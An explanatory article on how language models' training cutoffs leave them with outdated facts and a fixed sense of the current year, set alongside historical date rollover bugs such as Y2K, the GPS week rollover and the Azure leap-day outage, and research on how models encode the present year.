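# Hidden temporal assumptions in trained models and the lessons of date rollover bugs

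## Training cutoffs and facts that stop being true

A large language model is a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing, which ends at some date. What the model has learned about the present, such as who governs a country or what a medicine costs, describes the world at that date. Some of it becomes false as time passes, usually without an error message. Ordinary software has an older, related fault called the rollover bug, in which a program fails because a date passes a limit in its design. The Year 2000 problem is the best-known case.

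On 28 May 2025, journalists at Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT in Swedish, "Who is the Pope?" It named Francis, who had died on 21 April and been succeeded by Leo XIV. The exchange appears in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from four AI assistants. They found that outdated information was among the most common factual errors. In other answers, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after both had left office. All three men had held their positions for years, so these answers were outdated rather than invented.

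The fault has persisted beyond the models of 2025. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers the answers several leading chatbots gave when repeatedly asked 22 questions. Some of the chatbots still presented outdated information as current.

### What a model stores, and what reaches it later

A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine which word, or fragment of a word, it is likely to produce next. To set them, the developer runs text through the model, compares its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. Anthropic lists the training data for Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that a program generated.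 Between 2013 and early 2025, people who wrote about "the current pope" meant Francis, so training on their sentences makes the model more likely to produce his name. The weights contain no dated entry, such as "pope: Francis, from March 2013", that the developer could edit after his death.

In a second stage, called post-training, the developer trains the same weights on example conversations and graded answers so that the model follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. This stage is meant to shape the model's behavior more than to update its knowledge of recent events. The developer then fixes the weights and releases the model, and ordinary use does not change them.

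Information newer than the training data has to be supplied as text when the model is used. One way is through the system prompt, the instructions that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before the user's first message. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a passage from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The passage describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the passage, these events came after the training data ended, and the notice is Claude's only source of information about them.

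The other route is retrieval: software searches the web or a database and gives the model the results along with the question. In January 2026, after the United States attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the attack, and it denied that either event had happened. That version's training data ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review reported that when researchers at the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The accuracy of the answer therefore depended on whether ChatGPT searched, as well as on its training cutoff.

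Many programs built on language models never search the web. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search as one of the tools the model supports, but a customer who leaves it out gets answers based only on what the model learned in training. Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer either. In the broadcasters' study, Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same response. In another answer, it described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006.

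A model that has the correct date can still give outdated facts. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user corrected an answer about the papacy by pointing out that Leo XIV was now pope. The reply, which the National Catholic Register printed, denied that any Leo XIV existed and added, "As of right now (October 2025), the pope is still Pope Francis."

Outdated facts matter more when a model acts as an agent, working over many steps with tools and often a stored memory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, describes a model that can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents. The one person reading a chat may notice a wrong name, but an agent can take a long series of actions based on it before anyone looks.

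### A fact as a function of time

The function a(q, t) gives the right answer to question q at date t. For "Who is the pope?" the answer is Francis on any day from his election in March 2013 until his death. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea exact for facts that have a holder, such as an office or the ownership of a firm. It records each fact as a list of tenures with a first and a last day, and a(q, t) is the person or company whose tenure covers day t. The answer stays the same for months or years and then changes abruptly.

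For a given model, the fact has drifted when

a(q, cutoff) ≠ a(q, now).

This condition depends only on the state of the world at two dates. A fact can therefore drift whether or not the model ever learned it, and what happened between the two dates doesn't matter. A model whose data ended in 2020 would name Donald Trump as US president, which is correct in 2026 even though it was wrong for four years in between. Prices and populations move almost constantly, so someone also has to choose how large a difference counts as a change.

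Most questions don't state their as-of date, the date for which they need an answer. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah et al., 2025), a survey of research on questions that involve time, lists missing or implicit dates as a persistent difficulty both for people who label such questions and for those who score the answers. The as-of date for "Who is the prime minister?" is normally today. For "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?", it is a day in 1989, which the model must work out first. Drift matters only when the as-of date falls after the cutoff.

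Wrong answers about drifted facts are either stale recall, which was true in the training period and is now false, or confabulation, which was never true. Elbadry and colleagues give examples of both from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ended in September 2022. Asked for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the model answered Tom Wolf, who held the office at the cutoff but was succeeded by Josh Shapiro in January 2023. For the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it gave Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left at the end of 2020, so that answer was out of date before the training data ended. The paper labels cases like Wolf's "obsolete-current", but both answers are stale recall in the broad sense because both were once correct. For the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the model answered Bilić, who is not in the record of the club's coaches.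 That is confabulation if the record is complete, but if a coach of that name is missing from it, the answer could be stale recall.

Another example from the same model shows why a question has to state the date it is asking about. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, the model answered Toshiba, but the owner was already Sharp. The year 2020 is well inside the training period, so events after the cutoff cannot explain the mistake.

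The paper points out that existing classifications of model errors group stale recall and confabulation together as "factual fabrication". The two need different treatment. A stale answer was correct at an earlier date, and a newer source will usually correct it. It is also harder to catch by ordinary checking, because older sources support it. A reader can find Wolf named as governor of Pennsylvania in a 2021 article, but won't find Bilić at Lokomotiva in an article from any year.

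### Assumptions in writing and assumptions in weights

A temporal assumption is a belief about the present that a system relies on and that can become false merely because time passes. Some temporal assumptions are written down. A payroll program may keep the current tax rate in a settings file, where an accountant can see that the rate is last year's and replace it. The export-control notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt is also written down. Anyone with access to the prompt can read the notice's dates and its caveat that "Things may have developed since this notice". If a sentence in the notice goes out of date, someone can find it and delete it.

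A model's belief that Francis is pope has no separate location, because the weights that produce it also help produce much else. The practical way to discover the belief is to ask a question that brings it out. This works for questions somebody thinks to ask, but less well for unstated assumptions behind an answer, as when a model drafts a budget using prices from its training period without mentioning what year they come from.

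### Cutoff, release, use, retirement

A model's information ages from its knowledge cutoff, the latest date that the developer states for the training data, until people stop using the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 as the end of the model's training data, 1 September 2026 as its release date, and 1 September 2027 as the earliest date for its retirement, when Anthropic withdraws it. The model's information was therefore about two months old at release and will be at least fourteen months old at retirement. GPT-6 Astra started with a longer gap, between the cutoff of 30 April 2026 that OpenAI states and the announcement date of 3 September listed by LLM Reference, a catalogue of models.

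Small, cheap models can stay in service with much older data. When Fable 5.1 came out, Claude Haiku 4.5 was still the fastest model in Anthropic's line-up. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025. The Fable 5.1 page lists February 2025 for the same model because it uses a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The five-month gap reflects a general pattern. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it actually knows a given subject, is often earlier than its stated cutoff, partly because people keep writing about events long after they happen.

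In early December 2026, Anthropic's list of retirement dates, *Model deprecations*, still showed Haiku 4.5 as active, seven weeks after the earliest retirement date the company had set. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, so the model will stay available until at least February 2027, two years after its reliable cutoff. Customers can avoid relying on such old knowledge by moving to a newer model. The four models that Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended in November 2026, including the successor Haiku 5.5, all have a cutoff of June 2026.

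Retirement is the only event in this sequence that a program using the model is certain to detect. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, requests to it on the company's own platforms began to fail with an error code. No error had occurred when individual facts in the model went out of date. Some models, such as Llama 2, never reach a retirement date because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. Elbadry and colleagues compared Llama 2's answers with the facts as of April 2026, more than three and a half years after its cutoff.

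### How fast facts expire

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Take many facts of one kind, say the heads of companies, and suppose that each has the same chance of changing in any short interval, however long the present holder has been in place. Call the rate of change r per year. In a short time dt, a fraction r·dt of the facts that are still current will change, so the share S that remains current obeys dS/dt = −rS. Starting from S = 1 at the cutoff, the solution is S = exp(−rt), and

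share expired after t years = 1 − exp(−rt).

Under these assumptions the average tenure is 1/r, so an average of four years gives an r of 0.25 per year. For a model with a two-year-old cutoff, rt is 0.5 and the share of facts that have expired is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. The share is below half because 0.5 is the average number of changes per fact, and some posts change hands twice while others do not change at all. At the same rate, a model with a two-month-old cutoff, like Fable 5.1 at its release, would have about 4% of such facts wrong, rising to about 25% when the cutoff is fourteen months old.

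The time t should run from the effective cutoff. If that lies six months before the stated one, the 39% becomes 46%.

Some kinds of fact expire much faster than others. After two years, 86% of facts with an average tenure of one year have expired, compared with 10% of those with an average tenure of twenty years. Applying a single rate to everything a model has learned would be misleading, because the fast-changing facts expire early and leave the slow ones behind. In an equal mixture of those two kinds, 48% have expired after two years, but a calculation from the average of the two rates gives 65%. The formula also doesn't predict the share of wrong answers in actual use, which depends on what people ask and whether the system searches.

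The weakest assumption is that the chance of change is constant. Popes usually serve for life, and the chance of a vacancy rises as they age. The assumption fits offices with fixed terms even less well. A governor of Pennsylvania is very unlikely to leave office in an ordinary month and may be certain to leave on a known day in January. Llama 2's cutoff of September 2022 fell four months before a changeover, whereas a model with a February 2023 cutoff would probably have answered correctly for years. Across many offices whose holders each serve exactly four years, with changeover days spread evenly through the calendar, the share of answers out of date after two years is 2/4, or 50%, instead of the 39% that a constant chance gives. If all the changeovers fall on one day, as after a general election, the share can stay near zero for years and then jump.

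Laws with a set start date also change all at once. The United Kingdom banned the sale of disposable vapes from 1 June 2025, so it was true on 31 May that shops could sell them and false everywhere in the country the next day. An average rate of change is of little use in a case like this, but the date was public months in advance. A model can therefore have the coming change in its training data and still give the old rule after that date.

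## How date rollover bugs arise

A rollover bug arises when software stores or calculates dates by a rule that works up to a certain day and fails on the next. Programmers can often work out that day from the rule years in advance. A few related faults depend instead on events whose dates nobody can calculate, such as the accession of an emperor.

### Storage that runs out

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reports in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that they expected owners to replace the software long before the century ended. With two digits, the year after 99 is 00. A program that subtracts years to find the age of a woman born in 1964 gets 99 − 64 = 35 in 1999 and 00 − 64 = −64 in 2000. The program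 may then stop with an error or continue with the wrong age.

At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, a program called Pathlan kept running in early 2000 but gave wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. It calculated the risk from blood test results and the mother's age, weight and length of pregnancy. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported that the hospital traced the wrong estimates to the age. An official inquiry later put the number of incorrect results at 150. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, the women, most of them over 35, had been told that their risk was low when it was high. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions.

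Binary storage has limits that are harder to see. In 1964 the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) designed a 12-bit date format for the files on its PDP-6 computer. It kept the format in later systems, including TOPS-10 on the PDP-10, so that old programs would still run. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so twelve of them can represent 2¹² = 4,096 different values, from 0 to 4,095. TOPS-10 turned a date into a number with this formula:

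value = ((year − 1964) × 12 + (month − 1)) × 31 + (day − 1)

For 4 January 1975 that gives (11 × 12 + 0) × 31 + 3 = 4,095, the largest value that fits in twelve bits. The next day is 4,096, which needs a thirteenth bit. A program that kept only the lowest twelve bits got 0, which stands for 1 January 1964. The formula counts 31 days in every month, or 372 in every year, and 4,096 is 11 × 372 + 4. That is why DEC told customers to look for dates 11 years and 4 days too early, in a memorandum reprinted in the University of Queensland Computer Centre's *Newsletter* (1974).

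DEC's repair, called DATE75, added three bits and moved the limit to 2052. To stay compatible with existing programs, DEC put the new bits in unused positions, but some programs already used those positions for something else. For files on disk, *Date75 advisory* (1974), a notice to users, specified that the new bits were in a different word of memory from the other twelve, so a program had to read and write both parts correctly. Hoey (1985), in *Software alert*, recalled that on 5 January 1975 many programs took the date to be 1 January 1964, while others reported dates in 1986 or later. Such bugs remained frequent well into the spring, even though programmers had spent several tens of person-years on the conversion.

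The repair also created a new date on which programs might fail. The second added bit was first needed for 9 January 1986, which is stored as 8,192 (22 × 372 + 8). Four weeks before that date, Hoey warned TOPS-10 users that programmers who had patched their code in a hurry in 1975 might have assumed that every date would be earlier.

Unix and many systems modelled on it count the seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the count is stored as a signed 32-bit number, one bit holds the sign, which leaves 31 for the size and a maximum of 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. The count reaches this maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the stored value typically jumps to −2,147,483,648, which represents a time in December 1901. Programs that calculate future dates reach the limit sooner. For example, the last payment on a thirty-year mortgage taken out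 since late January 2008 is due after the 2038 limit.

NASA has already lost a spacecraft to a similar counter. The Deep Impact probe counted tenths of a second from 1 January 2000 in an unsigned 32-bit number, which can hold 2³² values. The counter reached its limit after 4,971 days, on 11 August 2013, the day the probe lost communication with Earth.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) has a shorter cycle. Its satellites broadcast the date as a week number and the seconds elapsed in that week, and receivers use this to set clocks as well as to find positions. The older civil signal has 10 bits for the week number, so the number returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. To work out the date, a receiver has to add the right multiple of 1,024 to the week number. According to the US government's *GPS Week Number Rollover*, the count returned to zero for the second time at 23:59:42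 UTC on 6 April 2019. A receiver that still added 1,024 weeks instead of 2,048 would have given a date in August 1999.

New York City's wireless network for public services failed that night. Its nodes relied on GPS for the precise time they needed to communicate, and their receivers ran outdated software. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), commissioned by the city, found that about ten agencies lost service and that the network was not fully restored until 17 April. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the failure disrupted traffic lights at 13,000 intersections and knocked out 40 police licence-plate readers. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which normally launched 56 weather balloons a day, stopped all launches. Some Boeing 787s displayed the wrong date, and airlines in China temporarily grounded them, according to *GPS Week Rollover grounds Aussie weather balloons,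 Boeing planes* (Cozzens, 2019).

Other receivers failed months or years away from the official date. A manufacturer can program a receiver to place every date within the 1,024 weeks after a chosen starting week, which postpones the jump to a day that varies by product. The Maritime & Coastguard Agency's *Safety Bulletin 25 Furuno navigation & communication equipment (incl GMDSS)* (2021) warned British ship operators that equipment with certain Furuno chips could jump from 2 January 2022 to 19 May 2002 and might then give wrong positions. The old signal's next rollover is due on 20 November 2038. Newer GPS signals have a 13-bit week number, which will not roll over until 2137.

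### Dates packed into ordinary numbers

Many organizations run Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, on their own machines. From one minute past midnight UTC on 1 January 2022, messages were stuck in the queue on all of these servers, according to Microsoft's *Email stuck in queue starting from "2022/1/1 00:01:00 UTC+0"*.

Exchange's malware scanner numbered its updates by date, with two digits each for the year, month, day, hour and minute. An update from the last minute of 2021 would be numbered 2112312359, which as an integer is below the signed 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647. The first minute of 2022 gives 2201010000, which exceeds the limit, as does every later number from that year.

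The value had the same storage limit as the Unix count but reached it sixteen years earlier because of how its digits were arranged. The problem would also be easy to miss in a search for date bugs, because the scanner used the value as a version number rather than to tell the time.

### Wrong calendar rules

Some programs have plenty of room for the date but calculate it wrongly. The commonest trap is the leap year. A year has a 29 February if it divides by 4, except that years ending in 00 must divide by 400. In the programming language Python, this line is a natural way to get the same day next year:

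`date.today().replace(year=date.today().year + 1)`

Suppose a program calculates the date one year from today by adding one to the year and keeping the month and day. On 29 February it stops with an error, because next year has no such day. It works on the other 1,460 days of the usual four-year cycle.

The same mistake caused an outage of Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, in 2012. Customers' programs ran in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. When a new virtual machine started, a small program inside it created a security certificate valid for one year and calculated the end date by adding one to the year. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) traces what happened from midnight UTC, when that calculation began to produce 29 February 2013.

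The certificate could not be created, so the small program stopped. Software on the physical server waited 25 minutes for the program to make contact, then restarted the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures, or 75 minutes, it reported that the server's hardware was broken. Azure's recovery system then moved the server's virtual machines to healthy servers. Starting them there triggered the same bug, so those servers were reported as broken too. A safety threshold eventually halted the recovery within each affected cluster of about 1,000 servers. Microsoft's developers found the bug 2 hours and 38 minutes after midnight UTC, and the company then stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, which it had never done before.

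The repair caused a second outage. In their hurry, engineers sent seven clusters an update containing an incompatible networking component, which disconnected every virtual machine in them, including those that had been working. They had tested the update on one server but had not checked whether its virtual machines could reach the network.

### Names and eras

Japan's traditional calendar counts years from the accession of each emperor and gives each reign an era name. Akihito's era, Heisei, began in January 1989, so software could convert a Gregorian year to a Heisei year by subtracting 1988, which made 2018 Heisei 30. Akihito abdicated on 30 April 2019, and his son Naruhito's era, Reiwa, began the next day. A program that still applied the old rule would convert 2020 to Heisei 32 instead of Reiwa 2.

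Much of the software had never handled a change of era, because computers had spread mostly during Akihito's reign. The government announced the new name only on 1 April, which left a month to test with it. Some older systems had never adopted Heisei and still counted years from the previous era, Shōwa. In those systems, 2025 was Shōwa 100, which doesn't fit in a two-digit year field.

A programmer can calculate from the code when a 12-bit date field will overflow, but nobody writing software in 1995 could have calculated when Japan's Heisei era would end, because that depended on how long the emperor reigned. The assumption that the era is Heisei is therefore more like a language model's outdated answer that Francis is pope than like the other faults described here, since both were correct until someone's tenure ended.

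### Expiry declared in advance

A security certificate, a file that a server presents to prove its identity, has an exact expiry time, after which other computers are supposed to refuse it. Certificates expire by design, partly to limit how long a thief could use a stolen certificate and its secret key.

In February 2013, a year after the leap-day failure, an Azure certificate expired. According to Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate*, this interrupted encrypted traffic to Azure's storage service worldwide and disrupted other services that depended on it. Unencrypted traffic, which didn't use the certificate, continued. Microsoft installed a new certificate on the affected clusters and confirmed full recovery on the evening of 23 February.

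A stated expiry date helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it. A certificate works normally until it expires, so users notice nothing as the date approaches. Someone has to obtain a replacement and install it on every machine in time.

The GPS rollover had been public knowledge for years too. In April 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security advised owners of important systems to contact their manufacturers and update their receivers. Gartner found that an update fixing the fault in New York was on sale before the rollover. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, would have had to visit every site to install it, and did not raise that option with the city. By then the city had been planning for years to shut the network down, and Gartner concluded that old technology due to be shut down gets less attention.

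### Crashes, wrong data and wrong order

A rollover bug can stop a program, give it wrong data or put its records in the wrong order. People usually notice a stopped program soonest, but they or their software may misidentify the cause. Azure's recovery software, for example, classified one such failure as a hardware fault. Microsoft later criticized the 75-minute delay in detecting that failure and said it would make such errors visible sooner.

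Wrong data can last much longer. The Sheffield screening errors went undetected for four months because the program kept producing risk estimates that looked normal. Cisco describes a GPS fault in some of its modems that is similarly easy to overlook because the time of day is correct, although the date is 7,168 days early. That is exactly 1,024 weeks, so the day of the week is also correct. Cisco planned no new software for these modems. It suggested, as one workaround, that other programs add the missing days, which turns a reported 1 February 2003 into 17 September 2022.

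Rollover bugs can make a program put dates in the wrong order. With two-digit years, a bank card valid until 00 looks as if it expired 99 years before one valid until 99. A TOPS-10 file saved on 5 January 1975 but dated 1964 would look older than almost everything else on the disk, so a program that deletes the oldest files first would remove it among the earliest. Each date may be plausible on its own, and the error shows only when the program sorts the dates or picks the latest.

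One fault can have several of these effects in turn. On 8 July 2026, the Australian telephone company Telstra replaced a timing unit in Melbourne to fix its power supply. The unit's GPS card lacked an update for the week rollover, so when the unit started up at 2:50 am, the card gave a date in November 2006, according to Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026). Nothing crashed immediately, but Telstra's time servers could take the time from one another, and the wrong date spread until most of the available sources gave it. Other equipment then accepted it.

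At about 4 am, equipment that connects phones to the network began to reset, and many users lost service. The wrong date also corrupted records for about 30,000 groups of internet addresses, which blocked access from those addresses even where the network had spare capacity. More than 600 emergency calls failed, and Telstra carried out welfare checks on the callers, according to Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage*.

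### Why ordinary tests miss them

Most tests use the current date. Microsoft could have tested its certificate calculation every day from 1 March 2008 to 28 February 2012 without seeing it fail. The first failure would have come on 29 February 2012, the day of the outage. Test examples can also share the program's assumption. If every birth date and test date falls in the 1900s, subtracting two-digit years always gives the right age.

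A clock-forward test, which sets the computer's date ahead, exposes some of these faults. DEC found that a quick test of one program with a date after 4 January 1975 was not enough, and that the whole system had to run for several hours. The subtler bugs often came from programs that reused a file's record without clearing both parts of the old date. Such a fault might not appear until the program had opened one file and then saved another. DEC's programmers found most of their problems in code they believed already followed the new rules.

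Some faults appear only when the device restarts after its rollover date. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report* that this type of timing unit had its own rollover date, 18 September 2022. Telstra's engineers put the Melbourne card into use three years later, in October 2025, and it apparently gave the correct date until the unit lost power the following July. Checking the date would have revealed the error only after the restart, but nobody checked it then, although Telstra had put the work in its highest risk category.

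In New York the delay lasted only hours. When the GPS receivers rolled over, the network's control centre began receiving alerts that nodes had lost their connection to the satellites. The nodes kept working on stored time and position data, so they would have passed a test of whether they could still communicate. They went down one by one during the night as the stored data expired.

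## How a language model comes to hold a present year

The programs that failed in Sheffield and New York took the date from a clock or a satellite signal and mishandled it. A language model has no clock, so unless someone puts the date in the prompt, its only evidence about the present year is its training text, which people wrote over many years.

In August 2026, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University published *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a study of which year models treat as the present and how they acquire it. The researchers used two tests. One measures the implied year (the paper's "associative" current year), which is the year a model treats as the present when it chooses between past and future tense. The other measures the stated year (the "declarative" current year), which is the year the model gives when asked what year it is.

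### The year implied by a verb

The tense test gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "In 1960 there" and records the probability of each possible next word. After 1960 a likely word is "was", and after 2040 it is "will". The researchers repeated this for every year in a range. They added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as past tense, and of "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The implied year is the first year y for which

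p(past | y) < p(present or future | y).

The present and future tenses count together because English often uses the present for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". On average, the five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability in every model tested.

The researchers tested 13 base models, which have not gone through post-training. The implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one year off in seven and was two years early in two. Eight of the nine misses were early. Adding a month to the sentence reduced the average error only to nine months, and OLMo2-7B then gave January 2029, five years too late.

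The result doesn't depend on one wording, since the switch from past to present also appeared with six other openings and with twelve sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

The implied year appears to follow from simple counts of how often each year occurs with each verb in the training text. The researchers could make these counts for the OLMo models because Ai2, the research institute that develops them, publishes its training data. OLMo 2 is trained first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The researchers applied their rule for the implied year to counts from samples of both collections and compared the results with those from the models.

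| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of "In [year] there" plus a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of year and verb in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' implied years stayed roughly level during training on one collection and rose when training moved to the next. Post-training then barely changed the implied years.

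### The year a model states

Base models continue a text instead of answering questions, so the researchers gave them ten openings such as "Today, the year is" and averaged the years they produced. The average was 2011 for OLMo2-1B, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and 2016 for OLMo2-7B. But both models chose verb tenses as if the year were 2023 or 2024.

After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, which uses example conversations, both models gave 2023 as the year in response to all ten prompts. The probability they assigned to their answer rose from about 6% to between 50% and 60%. The most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples was also 2023.

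To test whether the examples caused this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on altered versions of them. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of them, and the resulting model consistently gave 2021 as the present year. In other versions they added a fixed amount to the years, and the model's answer moved by almost exactly that amount. When they added 200 years, the model answered 2223. Training a model to answer questions therefore makes it settle on one year, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

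### Looking for the year inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) in a sentence. The researchers ran OLMo2-7B on pairs of sentence openings with different years, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They looked for one component of these numbers that, when copied from the second run into the first, would change the model's next word from "was" to "will".

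They found such a component at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Copying a randomly chosen component gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years called for the same tense anyway. Copying the right component from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed too. But in the early layers, copying it from numbers in sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" worked. The component in those layers seems to encode any number that looks like a year, whether or not it is a date.

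To test what determines the stated year, the researchers disabled parts of the model, five layers and one token at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. In the tense test, the year had mattered most. Here, the most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time, and the important layers varied with the wording. This result fits the training history, in which the two years come from different data at different stages, although a search over four kinds of prompt can't rule out a common mechanism.

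### Attempts to change the year

To update a model's sense of the present, a developer would need to change both years. The researchers tried three methods on versions of OLMo2-1B.

The simplest way to give a model a present year is to state it in the system prompt. This was tested with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a model without that fine-tuning. The year implied by the model's choice of tenses matched the target in only six cases (1.7%). Even those six may be coincidences, because the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model stated 1988 but chose its tenses as if the year were 2022.

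Fine-tuning on shifted years did slightly better. In all eight models the stated year came within a year of the target, but the implied year matched exactly in only one model, the one with a target of 2029. Shifts into the past had little effect on the implied year, which was 2020 for targets of 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017. Shifts into the future gave implied years of 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058. But over the whole range of years, the tense probabilities of those two models fitted the target worse than even odds on past and future would have.

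The last method, weight editing, slightly changes selected weights to alter one association. Editing the sentence "The current year is" changed the stated year to each of the eight targets, but the implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Editing the link between years and verbs moved the implied year to within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

Retraining or editing larger models was too expensive, so the researchers tested only the system prompt on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

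| Model | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The system prompt didn't reliably change both the stated and the implied year in any model, and size alone doesn't explain the differences. The results are less clear-cut than those for OLMo2-1B. In Qwen3.5-27B, the prompt moved the implied year to the target more than half the time, and in two of the smaller models the implied year matched the target more often than the stated year did. The largest model in the table has 27 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial models.

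A date in the system prompt can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes a model that answered a question about a facial nerve correctly with a 2026 date and wrongly with a 1959 date.

A year in the prompt can change which fact a model recalls. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which should end with Real Madrid, or with Juventus if the year is 2020. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they found that the year affects the answer in two ways. The model combines the year with the name, so its internal numbers for "Ronaldo" already favour the right club. It also passes information about the year directly to the last word of the prompt.

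Blocking either route made the right answer less probable, and copying the numbers for the name from the 2010 sentence into the 2020 one shifted the model's answer towards the 2010 club. The researchers used only questions that a model could answer correctly for at least two different years, so the study explains how the selection works but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. For a question without a year, such as "Who does Ronaldo play for?", the model has to rely on a date elsewhere in the prompt or on its training.

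### What the tense test leaves out

A model can use the right verb tenses for 2023 and still recall facts from 2015. The Stanford researchers found this when they tried to infer a model's present year from the facts it recalled. They asked OLMo models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 4% of the time, an outdated answer 81% of the time, and an answer that had never been correct 15% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time.

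The tense test also depends on the year being given as a number. When the researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", the models were more likely to use the past tense, even though those games are due in 2028. So although the implied year is good evidence of when the training data ends, it doesn't reliably indicate how old a particular answer will be.

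A model's apparent present year can depend on the test used. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years, covering every year from 1525 to 2524. They assumed that a model would distinguish most finely between years close to its own present, as people notice small differences more easily between nearby things. By this measure, the present was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, whereas the tense test gave 2022 for a smaller Llama 3.1 model. Li and colleagues caution that other properties of the numbers influence these estimates, and they used 2025 as the reference year for all models in the rest of their analysis.

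### Why facts lag behind the cutoff

One reason for old answers is that recent collections of web text contain many old pages. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this by measuring how well models predict successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Their measure was perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

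Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They took the month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

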